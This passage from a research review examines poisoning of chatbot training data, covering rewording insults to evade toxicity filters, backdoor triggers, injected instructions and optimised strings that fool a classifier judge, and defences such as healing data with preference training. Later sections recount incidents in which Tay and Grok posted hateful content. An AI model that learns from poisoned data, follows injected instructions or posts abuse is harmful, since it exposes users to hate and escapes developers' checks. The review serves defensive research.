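| Training filter (BERT) | 0.00% | 8.00% | 5.86% | 36.72% |
| Training filter (Perspective) | 0.04% | 6.04% | 10.86% | 31.00% |
| Two-stage filter | 0.00% | 1.70% | 5.42% | 18.24% |
| Control tokens | 0.08% | 7.26% | 6.62% | 33.52% |

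When the attacker used the original insults, every defence protected polite users almost completely. But toxic inputs still got toxic replies 5% to 11% of the time, compared with 0.64% after retraining without an attacker.

The number of insults that slipped through helps explain this. About 18,000 of the 60,000 training pairs were poisoned, and the BERT filter caught 96.67% of them, which left about 600 toxic pairs. An attacker who poisons 1% of conversations also adds about 600, and without a filter that produced toxic replies to 9.58% of toxic inputs. The filtered chatbot's rate was lower, at 5.86%, but the BERT model used as the filter also judged the replies. If the chatbot learned from the insults that BERT missed, BERT may also have missed some of the resulting replies.

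Adding a reply filter hardly helped against the original insults, lowering the rate of toxic replies to toxic inputs only from 5.86% to 5.42%. This is surprising because the same classifier screened the candidates and judged the final reply. If the filter worked as described, a reply could count as toxic only when the classifier had flagged all 20 candidates. DD-BART therefore seems to have generated no clean candidate for about one toxic input in 18. A developer could close this gap by sending a stock reply in such cases instead of the least toxic candidate.

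### What rewording does

Weeks and colleagues reworded the insults with TextFooler, an existing program that replaces words with synonyms until a classifier's label changes. The attacker needed no access to the defender's filter, because TextFooler tested its changes on the open classifier Detoxify instead. If no rewording got past Detoxify, the attacker sent the version with the lowest toxicity score. Detoxify and the BERT filter were both trained on Jigsaw's data, which probably helped the rewordings get past the filter too.

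The BERT model might also have missed reworded abuse in the chatbot's replies, so the researchers checked the replies with a new version trained on reworded insults. This version caught 73% of the toxic texts in its test.

Rewording the insults made them slightly less effective without a defence but much more effective against one. With the BERT training filter, the rate of toxic replies to toxic inputs rose from 5.86% to 36.72%, about what the original insults achieved at a 10% injection rate with no filter. The filter also no longer protected polite users, as 8% of clean inputs received toxic replies.

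The reply filter now helped, and the two-stage filter held the rate of toxic replies to 18.24% on toxic inputs and 1.70% on clean ones. This may be because DD-BART composes its own replies and doesn't always keep the synonyms that got the training examples past the classifier. Control tokens did about as badly as the training filter, which would make sense if the missed insults were marked clean.

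On BlenderBot, the defences cut the rate on toxic inputs from 40.06% to between 1% and 11% for the original insults, but only from 33.78% to between 13% and 16% for reworded insults. On the reworded insults, the two-stage filter was no better than filtering the training data with Perspective.

When Cheruvu and colleagues repeated this attack on DD-BART, the two-stage filter gave almost the same rates, 18.08% on toxic inputs and 1.7% on clean ones.

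### Why backdoors are easier to break

When the attack used no rewording, every defence reduced the backdoor's success on trigger inputs from about 90% or more to below 1%. Weeks and colleagues explain that a filter can stop a backdoor without catching every insult, as long as it removes enough of them to break the link between the trigger and the abuse.

The numbers of training pairs fit this explanation. At a 30% injection rate, about 7,200 pairs link the trigger to an insult. A filter that catches 96.67% of them leaves about 240. In the attack without a filter, that many pairs were too few for DD-BART to learn the link.

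An adaptive attacker can keep more of the link intact. These are the response toxicity rates on trigger inputs after rewording:

| Defence | DD-BART, varied insults | DD-BART, repetitive insults | BlenderBot, repetitive insults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.56% | 96.38% | 96.86% |
| Training filter (BERT) | 46.56% | 20.28% | 2.78% |
| Training filter (Perspective) | 38.70% | 9.00% | 2.40% |
| Two-stage filter | 13.38% | 0.08% | 0.16% |
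| Control tokens | 47.46% | 13.32% | 3.34% |

Repetitive insults create a stronger backdoor when there is no filter, but varied insults are more likely to get past one. This may be because repetitive insults share phrases. If the filter still recognises one of those phrases after rewording, it will remove every insult that contains it.

The attack on BlenderBot failed under every defence. Weeks and colleagues investigated and found that only 16.5% of the reworded insults also fooled the defender's classifier. They don't explain why so few did or give an equivalent figure for DD-BART, so it is hard to tell how unusual this was.

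Poor transfer may be only part of the reason the trigger worked just 2.78% of the time. If 16.5% of the 7,200 linking pairs passed the filter, BlenderBot still trained on nearly 1,200 of them. The unfiltered attack at a 5% injection rate used about as many, and its trigger worked 28.40% of the time. The insults that passed the filter may have been the unusual ones, and BlenderBot learned varied insults poorly even without a filter. Weeks and colleagues expect more advanced rewording methods to make this attack stronger.

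### How much do the filters miss?

The BERT filter's 96.67% recall was inflated because the same classifier had helped choose the injected text. A real developer wouldn't know what kind of abuse to expect, so Weeks and colleagues trained another filter on only one category of toxic comment, insults. It caught 70.05% of the injected text in DD-BART's data and 59.76% in BlenderBot's. At those detection rates, an attack with a 30% injection rate would leave toxic responses in about 11% and 15% of the remaining pairs, respectively.

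The filter's effectiveness also depends on its threshold. Weeks and colleagues first tried Perspective at 0.9, which they describe as the recommended setting, but it caught only 17.3% of the injected toxicity. About 26% of the remaining pairs would still have been toxic. They lowered the threshold to 0.5 for the tests reported above.

Cheruvu and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation service, like Perspective, recognised some kinds of subtler toxicity much better than others. The table gives the share of toxic examples that each service flagged:

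| Kind of reply | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a toxic remark | 69.5% | 84.0% |
| Gives a biased opinion | 83.7% | 50.5% |
| Ignores signs of distress, such as hints of self-harm | 36.5% | 19.7% |

The services have different weaknesses, so a developer who removed everything that either one flagged would catch at least 84% of the replies in the first two rows. The same approach would catch at most 56% of the replies that ignore distress, and it would reach 56% only if the two services never flagged the same example.

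Other ready-made classifiers also did poorly. A published filter built on the language model T5 had worked on several datasets, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 49% on offensive language and 60% on subtler toxicity. LLaMA-2-Chat, however, scored about 90% on both when used as a classifier.

Screening can also fail against harms other than toxicity. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) produced training data that passed a safety monitor but still made a model misaligned.

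### Filtering alone

To find out whether deleting flagged examples is enough, Cheruvu and colleagues filtered their poisoned datasets and trained three chatbots on what was left. These are the response toxicity rates in toxic contexts:

| Filter | BlenderBot, offensive | BART, offensive | LLaMA-2-Chat, offensive | BlenderBot, subtler | BART, subtler | LLaMA-2-Chat, subtler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
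| No poison, no filter | 4.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 13.1% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Poison, no filter | 14.2% | 22.8% | 50.8% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 59.6% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat as classifier | 6.5% | 12.6% | 28.2% | 42.6% | 52.1% | 44.1% |
| OpenAI | 9.6% | 15.1% | 38.0% | 60.2% | 75.3% | 53.0% |
| Perspective | 8.3% | 12.5% | 29.0% | 52.5% | 67.7% | 51.7% |

No filter reduced any chatbot's toxicity to the level seen after training on clean data. Even with filtering, LLaMA-2-Chat as the victim model gave toxic replies to at least 28.2% of toxic contexts. Nobody had reworded the poisoned data to evade the filters, so these failures come from ordinary classifier errors.

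When the toxicity was subtler, the best filter caught 83% of the 2,200 toxic pairs, leaving about 370 among some 20,000 pairs. Those few were enough to make chatbots trained on the filtered data give toxic replies to 43% to 52% of toxic contexts.

A filter's effect seems to depend as much on which toxic examples it misses as on how many. OpenAI's service caught more of the toxic pairs than Perspective did in both categories, yet every chatbot ended up more toxic after OpenAI's filtering than after Perspective's. For subtler toxicity, this is probably because most of the examples were replies agreeing with a toxic remark, and Perspective was better at recognising those replies.

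Cheruvu and colleagues report that the filters caused minimal loss of quality in normal conversation. The two commercial services wrongly flagged less than 0.5% of harmless pairs. LLaMA-2-Chat wrongly flagged 2% to 3%, or nearly 600 of the 28,000 harmless pairs in the offensive dataset. Vicuna-13B, a chat model without the same safety training, would have been a worse filter because it wrongly flagged 13%.

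A classifier can also guide training without deleting anything. In StarDSS, a method from 2025, a safety model scores a response every few tokens, and training reinforces the safe parts and suppresses the unsafe ones. When Cheruvu and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-2-Chat with subtler toxicity, the toxicity rate fell only from 59.6% to 54.3%, which they attribute to inaccurate scores from the safety model. Training also failed in one of three trials, and in another the chatbot's perplexity rose to about 229, compared with about 6 for the undefended chatbot. They used the settings StarDSS's developers recommend, so different settings might have worked better on this data.

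Deleting toxic pairs also leaves the chatbot little chance to learn better answers to hostile or distressed messages. The harmless data came from friendly small talk, which contained few such messages, so many of the examples of how to answer them that remain after filtering are toxic ones the classifier missed. Cheruvu and colleagues therefore went on to replace flagged replies with safe ones and train the chatbot to prefer them.

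## What helps when a filter misses toxic examples?

Missed toxic examples do less damage if the developer uses the ones the filter catches to teach the chatbot better replies. Cheruvu and colleagues built a defence called Optimus on this idea. Chatbots trained with it were usually no more toxic than chatbots trained on clean data, even when the filter missed more than a third of the toxic examples. Developers can also judge each user by all their messages together. This may expose an attacker whose individual messages pass the filter, but researchers have tested it mainly on safety classifiers rather than chatbots.

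### Replacing toxic replies with harmless ones

Optimus begins with a toxicity classifier that flags suspect context-response pairs. The developer keeps the context of each flagged pair and replaces the response with a harmless one. Cheruvu and colleagues call the result healing data. One version always uses the same canned reply, in which the chatbot apologises for not knowing what to say and thanks the user for talking. In the other, LLaMA-2-Chat writes an empathetic reply to fit the context. If someone asks about legalising hate crimes, for example, it declines to promote hatred and suggests changing the subject.

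OpenAI's moderation service, one of the classifiers tested, caught about 55% of the 12,000 offensive pairs. Deleting the caught pairs would leave about 5,400 toxic replies in the training data. Healing also leaves those 5,400 but adds about 6,600 examples of polite answers to similar messages.

The table gives the response toxicity rates in toxic contexts after fine-tuning on the healed data:

| Classifier and healing reply | BlenderBot, offensive | BART, offensive | LLaMA-2-Chat, offensive | BlenderBot, subtler | BART, subtler | LLaMA-2-Chat, subtler |
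|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poison, no defence | 4.6% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 13.1% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Poison, no defence | 14.2% | 22.8% | 50.8% | 69.9% | 79.8% | 59.6% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, canned | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, contextual | 0% | 0% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 7.6% |
| OpenAI, canned | 0% | 0% | 7.3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 14.4% |
| OpenAI, contextual | 0% | 0% | 27.5% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 19.5% |
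| Perspective, canned | 0% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 13.7% |
| Perspective, contextual | 0% | 0.2% | 14.9% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

With every classifier, healing made BlenderBot and BART less toxic than training on clean data had. It also worked far better than deletion. BART still gave toxic replies to 75.3% of toxic contexts after the pairs with subtler toxicity that OpenAI's service flagged were deleted, but to at most 0.5% after the same pairs were healed.

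Unlike BlenderBot and BART, LLaMA-2-Chat remained more toxic than after clean training in six of its twelve tests, all with the two commercial classifiers. A developer who had tried healing only on the two older models would have wrongly concluded that any of the three classifiers was good enough for all three models. As with the attacks, the experiments don't show which of LLaMA-2-Chat's differences from the other two explains this. It was the best imitator of the three, so it may have learned both the polite replies and the toxic ones the filter missed, while the smaller models ended up polite.

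The canned reply worked better than the contextual one in all six comparisons on LLaMA-2-Chat. One repeated sentence is probably easier to learn than thousands of different ones, just as repetitive insults made a stronger backdoor. But a canned reply is a poor answer to someone who hints at self-harm, and the toxicity rate doesn't reflect that. Cheruvu and colleagues prefer contextual replies because they fit the conversation better.

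The classifiers that judged the results of the contextual version were trained on data that included contextual healing replies. This was reasonable, since classifiers trained without such replies might misjudge them, but it could also bias them toward accepting anything written in that style.

### Training the chatbot to prefer the harmless reply

Optimus has a further step for cases where healing isn't enough. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same message, one better and one worse. Here the better answer is the healing reply *r*ₕ and the worse one is the toxic reply *r*ₜₒₓ that it replaced. Training adjusts the chatbot to maximise

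$$\mathbb{E}_{(c,\,r_h,\,r_{tox})}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{M_\theta(r_h \mid c)}{M_{ref}(r_h \mid c)} - \beta \log \frac{M_\theta(r_{tox} \mid c)}{M_{ref}(r_{tox} \mid c)}\right)\right]$$

*M*_θ is the chatbot in training, and *M*_ref is a frozen copy of it made after fine-tuning on the healed data. The first fraction compares how probable the two models make the healing reply in context *c*, and the second does the same for the toxic reply. The expression in the large brackets therefore grows when the chatbot makes the healing reply more probable, or the toxic one less probable, relative to the frozen copy. The logistic function *σ* converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is the average over all the flagged pairs. The constant *β* controls how closely the chatbot stays to the frozen copy. With a lower *β*, the chatbot has to move further from the copy to get the same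 score.

The two models are identical at the start, so both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the score is log 0.5, or −0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the healing reply and cuts the probability of the toxic reply to a tenth of what it was. The score then rises to −0.34 if *β* is 0.3, the value Cheruvu and colleagues used.

Ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of the replies in the dataset. DPO also lowers the probability of particular bad replies, so it teaches the model what not to say. He and Glass had found this missing from the usual training objective. DPO can only do this directly for toxic replies that the classifier caught. It helps with the ones the classifier missed only if the chatbot generalises from the caught replies to others.

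On LLaMA-2-Chat, it apparently did:

| Classifier and healing reply | Offensive, healing only | Offensive, with DPO | Subtler, healing only | Subtler, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat, canned | 0.9% | 0.2% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat, contextual | 7.1% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI, canned | 7.3% | 2.8% | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI, contextual | 27.5% | 15.4% | 19.5% | 9.7% |
| Perspective, canned | 1.9% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 8.2% |
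| Perspective, contextual | 14.9% | 6.2% | 16.9% | 7.7% |

Of these rates, only the 15.4% is still above the rate after clean training. But DPO needs to be preceded by fine-tuning on healing data. When Cheruvu and colleagues skipped that step, the rate for subtler toxicity was 30.87%, compared with 3.2% for the full procedure.

Adding DPO to fine-tuning roughly doubles the training time. For the dataset with subtler toxicity, the two together took 2.49 hours on two GPUs, compared with 1.22 hours for fine-tuning alone. Classifying the data and writing the healing replies took another 1.63 hours. The chatbot also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary human replies. In the offensive tests, its perplexity was between 5.8 and 6.3 with Optimus, 5.31 with poisoned data and no defence, and 4.27 with clean data.

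A developer using DPO has to choose how many passes to run and what value of *β* to use. With Perspective as the classifier and contextual replies, the rate for subtler toxicity was 15.7% after one pass and 7.5% after three. The effect of *β* is less certain. The rate was 10.9% with *β* at 0.3 and 7.5% with *β* at 0.1, but the main results give 7.7% for what appear to be the same settings as the 10.9%, so differences of three points may be due to chance.

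Optimus also lowered LLaMA-2-Chat's rates on clean data, from 8.8% to 6.7% in the offensive test and from 13.1% to 6.4% in the subtler one, so a developer doesn't need to know whether a dataset is poisoned before using Optimus.

### How much can the classifier miss?

To find the limits of Optimus, Cheruvu and colleagues deliberately weakened the classifier. They made it miss most examples of one kind of subtler toxicity while it detected the other kinds as usual, then trained LLaMA-2-Chat with the full procedure. These are the overall response toxicity rates, to compare with 13.1% after clean training and about 60% without a defence:

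| Share of the weakened kind that the classifier caught | Biased opinions | Agreement with toxic remarks | Ignored signs of distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 13.6% | 46.0% | 9.8% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 37.6% | 8.3% |
| 35% | 12.9% | 28.7% | 9.6% |
| 45% | 10.4% | 28.3% | 8.2% |

The Optimus paper concludes that Optimus tolerates extreme bias in a classifier. That conclusion is fair for biased opinions and ignored distress, but not for toxic agreement. Even with a classifier that caught 45% of the toxic agreement examples, the chatbot was more than twice as toxic as one trained on clean data.

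The published detection rates imply that toxic agreement made up about 42% of the 2,200 toxic pairs, so a classifier that caught 15% of the agreement pairs would have missed about 790 of them. At the same detection rate, it would have missed about 550 biased opinions or 530 replies that ignored distress. The difference in missed pairs looks too small to explain a rate more than three times as high. Agreement may be easier to learn than the other two kinds.

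An attacker who knew which kind of toxicity a classifier handled badly could send only that kind. The classifier would then also supply few examples of other kinds of toxicity for DPO to learn from. The test didn't include such an attack.

### Attacks on Optimus itself

Cheruvu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own defence. Their best classifier, LLaMA-2-Chat, is given each conversation and asked whether it would be safe to continue, so an attacker can put instructions to the classifier in the poisoned examples. When the researchers added a plain instruction to answer "yes", the classifier caught slightly more toxic examples than before. The instruction failed because they had put their own question after the conversation. If they had put it first, the share of toxic examples caught would have been 38 percentage points lower.

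In a stronger attack, the attacker appended an optimised string of tokens to each poisoned example. The share of toxic examples that the classifier caught fell by 52 percentage points, yet LLaMA-2-Chat gave toxic replies in only 7.9% of toxic contexts after training with Optimus. This seems to conflict with the poor results for toxic agreement, where the classifier missed a similar share of examples. The strings may have weakened the attack by making the poisoned examples less like real conversation. Even without a defence, the toxic reply rate was 47.3% with the strings added, compared with 59.6% for the original examples.

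The most damaging attack added a string to the context so that the model writing the healing reply would produce something toxic. This worked for 10.54% of the contexts, so DPO trained the chatbot to prefer some toxic replies. The chatbot's final toxicity rate was 17.3%, compared with 50.06% without a defence and 13.1% after clean training. The researchers gave the attacker an unusual advantage by letting them develop the attack on the same model that the defender used. A developer could avoid this attack by using canned replies instead of model-written ones.

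Optimus did best against the attack by Weeks and colleagues on DD-BART, with insults reworded to evade a filter:

| Defence | Indiscriminate attack, clean inputs | Indiscriminate attack, toxic inputs | Backdoor attack, clean inputs | Backdoor attack, trigger inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.76% | 54.78% | 1.16% | 62.18% |
| Two-stage filter | 1.70% | 18.08% | 0.16% | 15.56% |
| Optimus, contextual | 0.02% | 0.64% | 0.02% | 0.04% |

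The 0.64% matches the rate that Weeks and colleagues measured on toxic inputs after retraining DD-BART with no attacker. But this attacker had reworded the insults to fool Detoxify, and LLaMA-2-Chat may recognise many insults that Detoxify misses. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from healing and DPO.

### Why StarDSS did well in one study and badly in another

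StarDSS also tries to make training less dependent on a yes-or-no filter. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up!*, designed it for responses that are partly safe and partly harmful. At each token *t*, training minimises

$$s_t\,\bigl(-\log M_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})\bigr) + (1-s_t)\,\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_t$$

The guardrail, a safety classifier, gives the response so far a safety score *s*ₜ from 0 to 1. The first part is ordinary fine-tuning, which trains the chatbot to predict the next token. KLₜ measures how far the chatbot's predictions have moved from the original model's, and *λ* sets the weight of that penalty. Together, the two parts train the chatbot on responses that look safe and pull it back towards its original behaviour when they look harmful.

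Peng and colleagues found that StarDSS coped well with an imperfect guardrail. They fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model entirely on harmful examples and then sent it harmful requests. The model answered safely 89% of the time with StarDSS, 79% with filtering alone and 3% with no defence. When they switched from a guardrail that missed 3% of the harmful examples to one that missed 18%, the share of safe answers fell by 23 percentage points with filtering but by only about 4 with StarDSS.

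These results are hard to reconcile with the 54.3% toxicity rate and unstable training that Cheruvu and colleagues got from StarDSS on LLaMA-2-Chat. The difference may be due to the kind of harm tested. Peng and colleagues mostly used answers to dangerous requests, which guardrails are built to recognise, while Cheruvu and colleagues used subtler kinds of toxicity, which the guardrail often missed. If the guardrail rates a toxic reply as safe, StarDSS trains on it as usual. StarDSS's theoretical upper limit on how harmful the chatbot can become accounts for such errors by including the guardrail's worst-case miss rate.

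Optimus's developers also ran the comparison themselves, on data they had assembled. StarDSS used a different classifier from Optimus. A fairer test would give both methods the same classifier and tune them on the same data.

### Judging users instead of messages

An attacker may get most insults past a filter by rewording them, but the filter will probably still catch a few messages from each account. Suppose it flags 30% of reworded insults and 0.5% of harmless messages, and the developer discards everything from any user with at least two flags in ten messages. If the errors are independent, this rule removes 85% of the attacker's accounts and 0.1% of honest users. If the attacker sends only five messages from each account, the rule removes 47% of those accounts. Real errors aren't independent, since a good rewording method might work every time, and an honest user who often discusses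 racism might be flagged repeatedly.

User-level detection worked fairly well against some of the trolls that Ju and colleagues simulated. In one test, trolls made up half the users and gave the wrong label 80% of the time, which raised the safety classifier's error rate from 4% to 31%.

To find the trolls' wrong labels, the researchers split the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part left out. They removed all data from users who disagreed with the model too often, then removed any remaining messages whose labels didn't match the predictions. This cut the error rate to 12%. Removing only individual messages left it at 19%, and removing only whole users left it at 23%, partly because that also discarded the trolls' correct labels. With perfect knowledge of the trolls, the error rate would have been 8%.

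The combined method failed in the case closest to an injection attack, where trolls send only disguised toxic messages and label them all safe. It raised the error rate from 21% to 28%, and the two other user-based methods raised it further.

Removing individual messages also raised the error rate, to 31%, so judging users may not have been the problem. Ju and colleagues point out that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of these disguised messages, so the checking models had little chance to learn what was wrong with them. Removing all the troll data would have cut the error rate to 5%, so better detection could still make this approach work.

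A chatbot developer can check suspect data with a model that wasn't trained on it. On conversations from BlenderBot 3, Ju and colleagues used an existing safety classifier and combined its score for each message with the average score of the same user's other messages. This found poor-quality messages more accurately than scoring each one alone. They didn't train a chatbot on the filtered conversations, so it isn't known how much toxicity the filtering would prevent.

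### Asking several users about each message

If trolls outnumber honest users and agree with each other, checking labels against the majority makes matters worse. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) borrowed a solution from automated essay marking. Several users label each message, and a statistical method called latent class analysis estimates how each user tends to label safe and unsafe messages. The method doesn't use the messages' text, so it needs very little computing power.

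The method can learn from people who are reliably wrong. Suppose 30% of messages are unsafe, and three users label one of them. Two are trolls who give the wrong label 95% of the time, and both call it safe. The third is honest, is right 95% of the time, and calls it unsafe. A majority vote would accept the message as safe. Once the method has estimated how often each user is wrong, it calculates a probability above 99.9% that the message is unsafe.

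Ilagan simulated 50 users labelling 200 messages, with five users per message. The method recovered the correct labels very accurately even when 90% of users were trolls, as long as the trolls nearly always gave the wrong answer. When the trolls labelled at random, it did badly and was sometimes worse than a majority vote. An attacker who knew about the method could therefore defeat it by labelling at random.

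Ilagan's method also has to identify which of its two groups of messages is safe, and Ilagan assumes it's the larger one. An attacker who wrote most of the messages in a batch could make that assumption false and reverse every label. Each user has to label about 20 messages, roughly five times as many as Ju and colleagues' method would need, and may have to read abuse or other people's private conversations to do it. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the two methods directly.

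### Looking inside the model

A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers called hidden states. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, so a developer with a few known toxic examples can search the training data for others with similar hidden states. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested this by hiding fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search scored 0.989 on a scale where 1 means every unsafe example ranks above every harmless one. WildGuard, an ordinary safety classifier, scored 0.827.

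The ranking reversed when the researchers added examples of safe replies to toxic messages. The hidden-state search fell to 0.585 because it confused these examples with the unsafe ones, while WildGuard barely changed, at 0.817. Healing adds this kind of reply, often thousands of them, so a developer using both methods would have to search the data before healing it.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients instead of hidden states. Its method looks for training examples that would push the model's parameters in the same direction as known unsafe examples. In principle, this finds the examples that do the most damage rather than those that sound worst. The method scored 52.0% on ToxicChat, here the dataset of real user messages, compared with 44.5% for WildGuard. On a dataset of more explicit harm, however, it scored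 74.1%, compared with WildGuard's 85.9%.

On the more explicit dataset, Llama 3 8B was still safer after Pan and colleagues removed the 100 examples their method ranked highest. It gave unsafe answers to 5% of test prompts, compared with 15% when WildGuard chose the examples to remove. The test had only 20 prompts, so these percentages represent one unsafe answer and three.

Some training data weakens a model's safety without containing anything toxic. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, looked for such data using the layer that most affects whether the model refuses a request. They ranked training examples by how much closer their hidden states at that layer were to those of harmful answers than to those of refusals. After Llama 3.1 was fine-tuned on the 1,000 examples closest to harmful answers, 39% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 18.5%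 after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples. Removing such examples from larger datasets had a much smaller effect. In one of the better cases, the success rate was 22%, compared with 28% after removing random examples. The method requires a model that already refuses harmful requests, so it wouldn't work on BART or DialoGPT.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) checks the finished model instead of the data. The method compares a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, ignores changes that seem to reflect only writing style, and measures what is left. On a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, it separated contaminated from clean versions almost perfectly when only 1% of the training examples were harmful. Testing the model's output revealed nothing until 7.5% were harmful. The abstract extends the 1% result to four models, but the comparison across models reports that three of the four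 scored at least 0.95 out of 1 with 5% harmful data.

A developer could use a check like this to catch poisoning that a filter missed, but would then have to find the responsible examples some other way. The check also needs a model fine-tuned on clean data for comparison, which is hard to produce if all the available conversations are suspect. Parekh's harmful examples were bad medical advice, so it is not yet known whether insults or toxic agreement leave an equally clear trace.

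## Are deployed products and today's assistants exposed?

Public chatbots have posted hateful material many times, but where the cause is well documented, the conversation or the developer's instructions led to it rather than retraining. Some of today's assistants learn from their users, though probably not by copying what users write, the practice that Weeks and colleagues exploited. An attacker would more likely have to vote on the assistant's replies or plant text on the web. Researchers have changed models in both ways, but in the main experiments they planted false claims, insecure code or gibberish, not insults.

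### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline about 16 hours later. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some racist or praising Hitler. Microsoft apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack" on a "specific vulnerability", but The Next Web (2016) pointed out that it did not explain what the vulnerability was. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson said users had abused Tay's "commenting skills".

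Microsoft's statements neither confirm nor rule out the common description of Tay as a chatbot that its users trained to be racist. Many of the offensive tweets came from users telling Tay to repeat after them, which requires no learning. Others weren't repetitions, such as when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened and Tay replied that it was made up. That answer could have come from Tay's original training data, earlier messages in the conversation, or learning from other users that day.

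Outsiders would need to know whether Tay's parameters changed during those 16 hours, and whether it became ruder to people who hadn't provoked it, to separate these explanations. Tay is therefore good evidence that groups of people will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but weak evidence that they succeed through retraining.

### Luda

In December 2020, the South Korean company Scatter Lab released Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company withdrew it the next month after it made hostile remarks about lesbians and other minorities. Scatter Lab had built Luda from private messages that people had submitted to another of its apps. Luda chose its replies from a stock of sentences that real people had written, so it could repeat their prejudices without an attacker planting anything. Some users also tried to provoke it, which contributed, but the main cause seems to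 have been the choice of data and poor screening.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta's BlenderBot 3 is much better documented, because Meta published both the conversations and its experiments with retraining on them. Meta opened the chatbot to adults in the United States in August 2022. It planned to retrain the model in large batches rather than after each conversation, so a troll could not change the chatbot's behaviour the same day. A safety classifier and a keyword list checked both sides of the conversation, and the chatbot changed the subject if either found a problem.

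In an early sample, crowdworkers judged about 13% of users' messages rude or inappropriate. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed a larger set of 2.46 million user messages in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*. Crowdworkers labelled about 7,000 of these and judged 10.3% of them inappropriate. In conversations the researchers called adversarial, where the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of messages, 23% of users' messages were inappropriate, compared with 4.8% in the rest.

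The chatbot's replies were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in adversarial conversations and 0.59% in the others. These rates imply that adversarial conversations, although the minority, produced about three-fifths of the inappropriate replies. The immediate cause was the conversational context, since Meta had not yet retrained the model on these conversations.

Xu and colleagues then did what an injection attacker would hope for, and trained a 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 on everything that users had written. They compared this with training on the chatbot's own replies. A reward model, which is a classifier trained to predict whether people would call a reply good, scored the results:

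| Data added to training | Replies rated good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| Public conversation datasets | 82.9% |
| The same, plus all user messages | 79.0% |
| The same, plus all chatbot replies | 84.2% |
| The same, plus chatbot replies with users' own votes | 85.1% |
| The same, plus chatbot replies labelled good or bad by the reward model | 90.4% |

Training the chatbot to imitate its users made it worse. This is the closest thing to a field test of dialogue-based learning with real trolls, but the score covers all kinds of bad replies, including nonsense, rather than toxicity alone. The researchers also suggest that training on user messages may have done badly partly because the test used the chatbot's side of the conversation.

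Teaching the chatbot which replies were good raised its general quality, but its share of safe replies in the most hostile test conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then replaced unsafe replies in the training data with a single canned sentence, much as the simplest version of Optimus does. The share of safe replies rose to 99.4%, but the share rated good fell to 39.7%, probably because the chatbot gave the canned sentence in harmless conversations too. Varying the sentence, and training the chatbot not to use it in harmless conversations, brought the share rated good back up to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies were safe in the most hostile test. A developer who uses canned replies as a defence should test the chatbot on ordinary conversation as well.

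### Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update late the previous evening had added outdated instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts and stayed live for 16 hours. xAI tested parts of the instructions separately and blamed three, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

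In the part of its statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI says these lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already present in the same thread. By this account, the instructions and the context together caused the behavior. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* also reports that xAI blamed the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts, rather than the underlying model.

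The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Instructions can only bring out language that a model can already produce, so Grok's training must have contributed. Engadget also reports that Grok sometimes made Nazi references unprompted, which is hard to explain as imitation of a hostile thread. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that two months earlier, when Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

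In March 2026, users drew further abuse from Grok simply by asking it for "vulgar" comments. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) reports that it responded with racist abuse about Islam and Hinduism. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the Hillsborough disaster, which killed 97 people. The Sky Sports report with the same title adds that some requests containing the word "vulgar" got no reply, which may mean that xAI had begun to block them.

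In August, users apparently got Grok to repeat offensive text they had put in their X profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants* (2026). A similar trick worked on Tay ten years earlier. Both of the 2026 incidents were query-time attacks, since the users supplied the request or the text and didn't need to change the model. But Grok posts its replies in public, so the abuse reached many people who hadn't asked for it.

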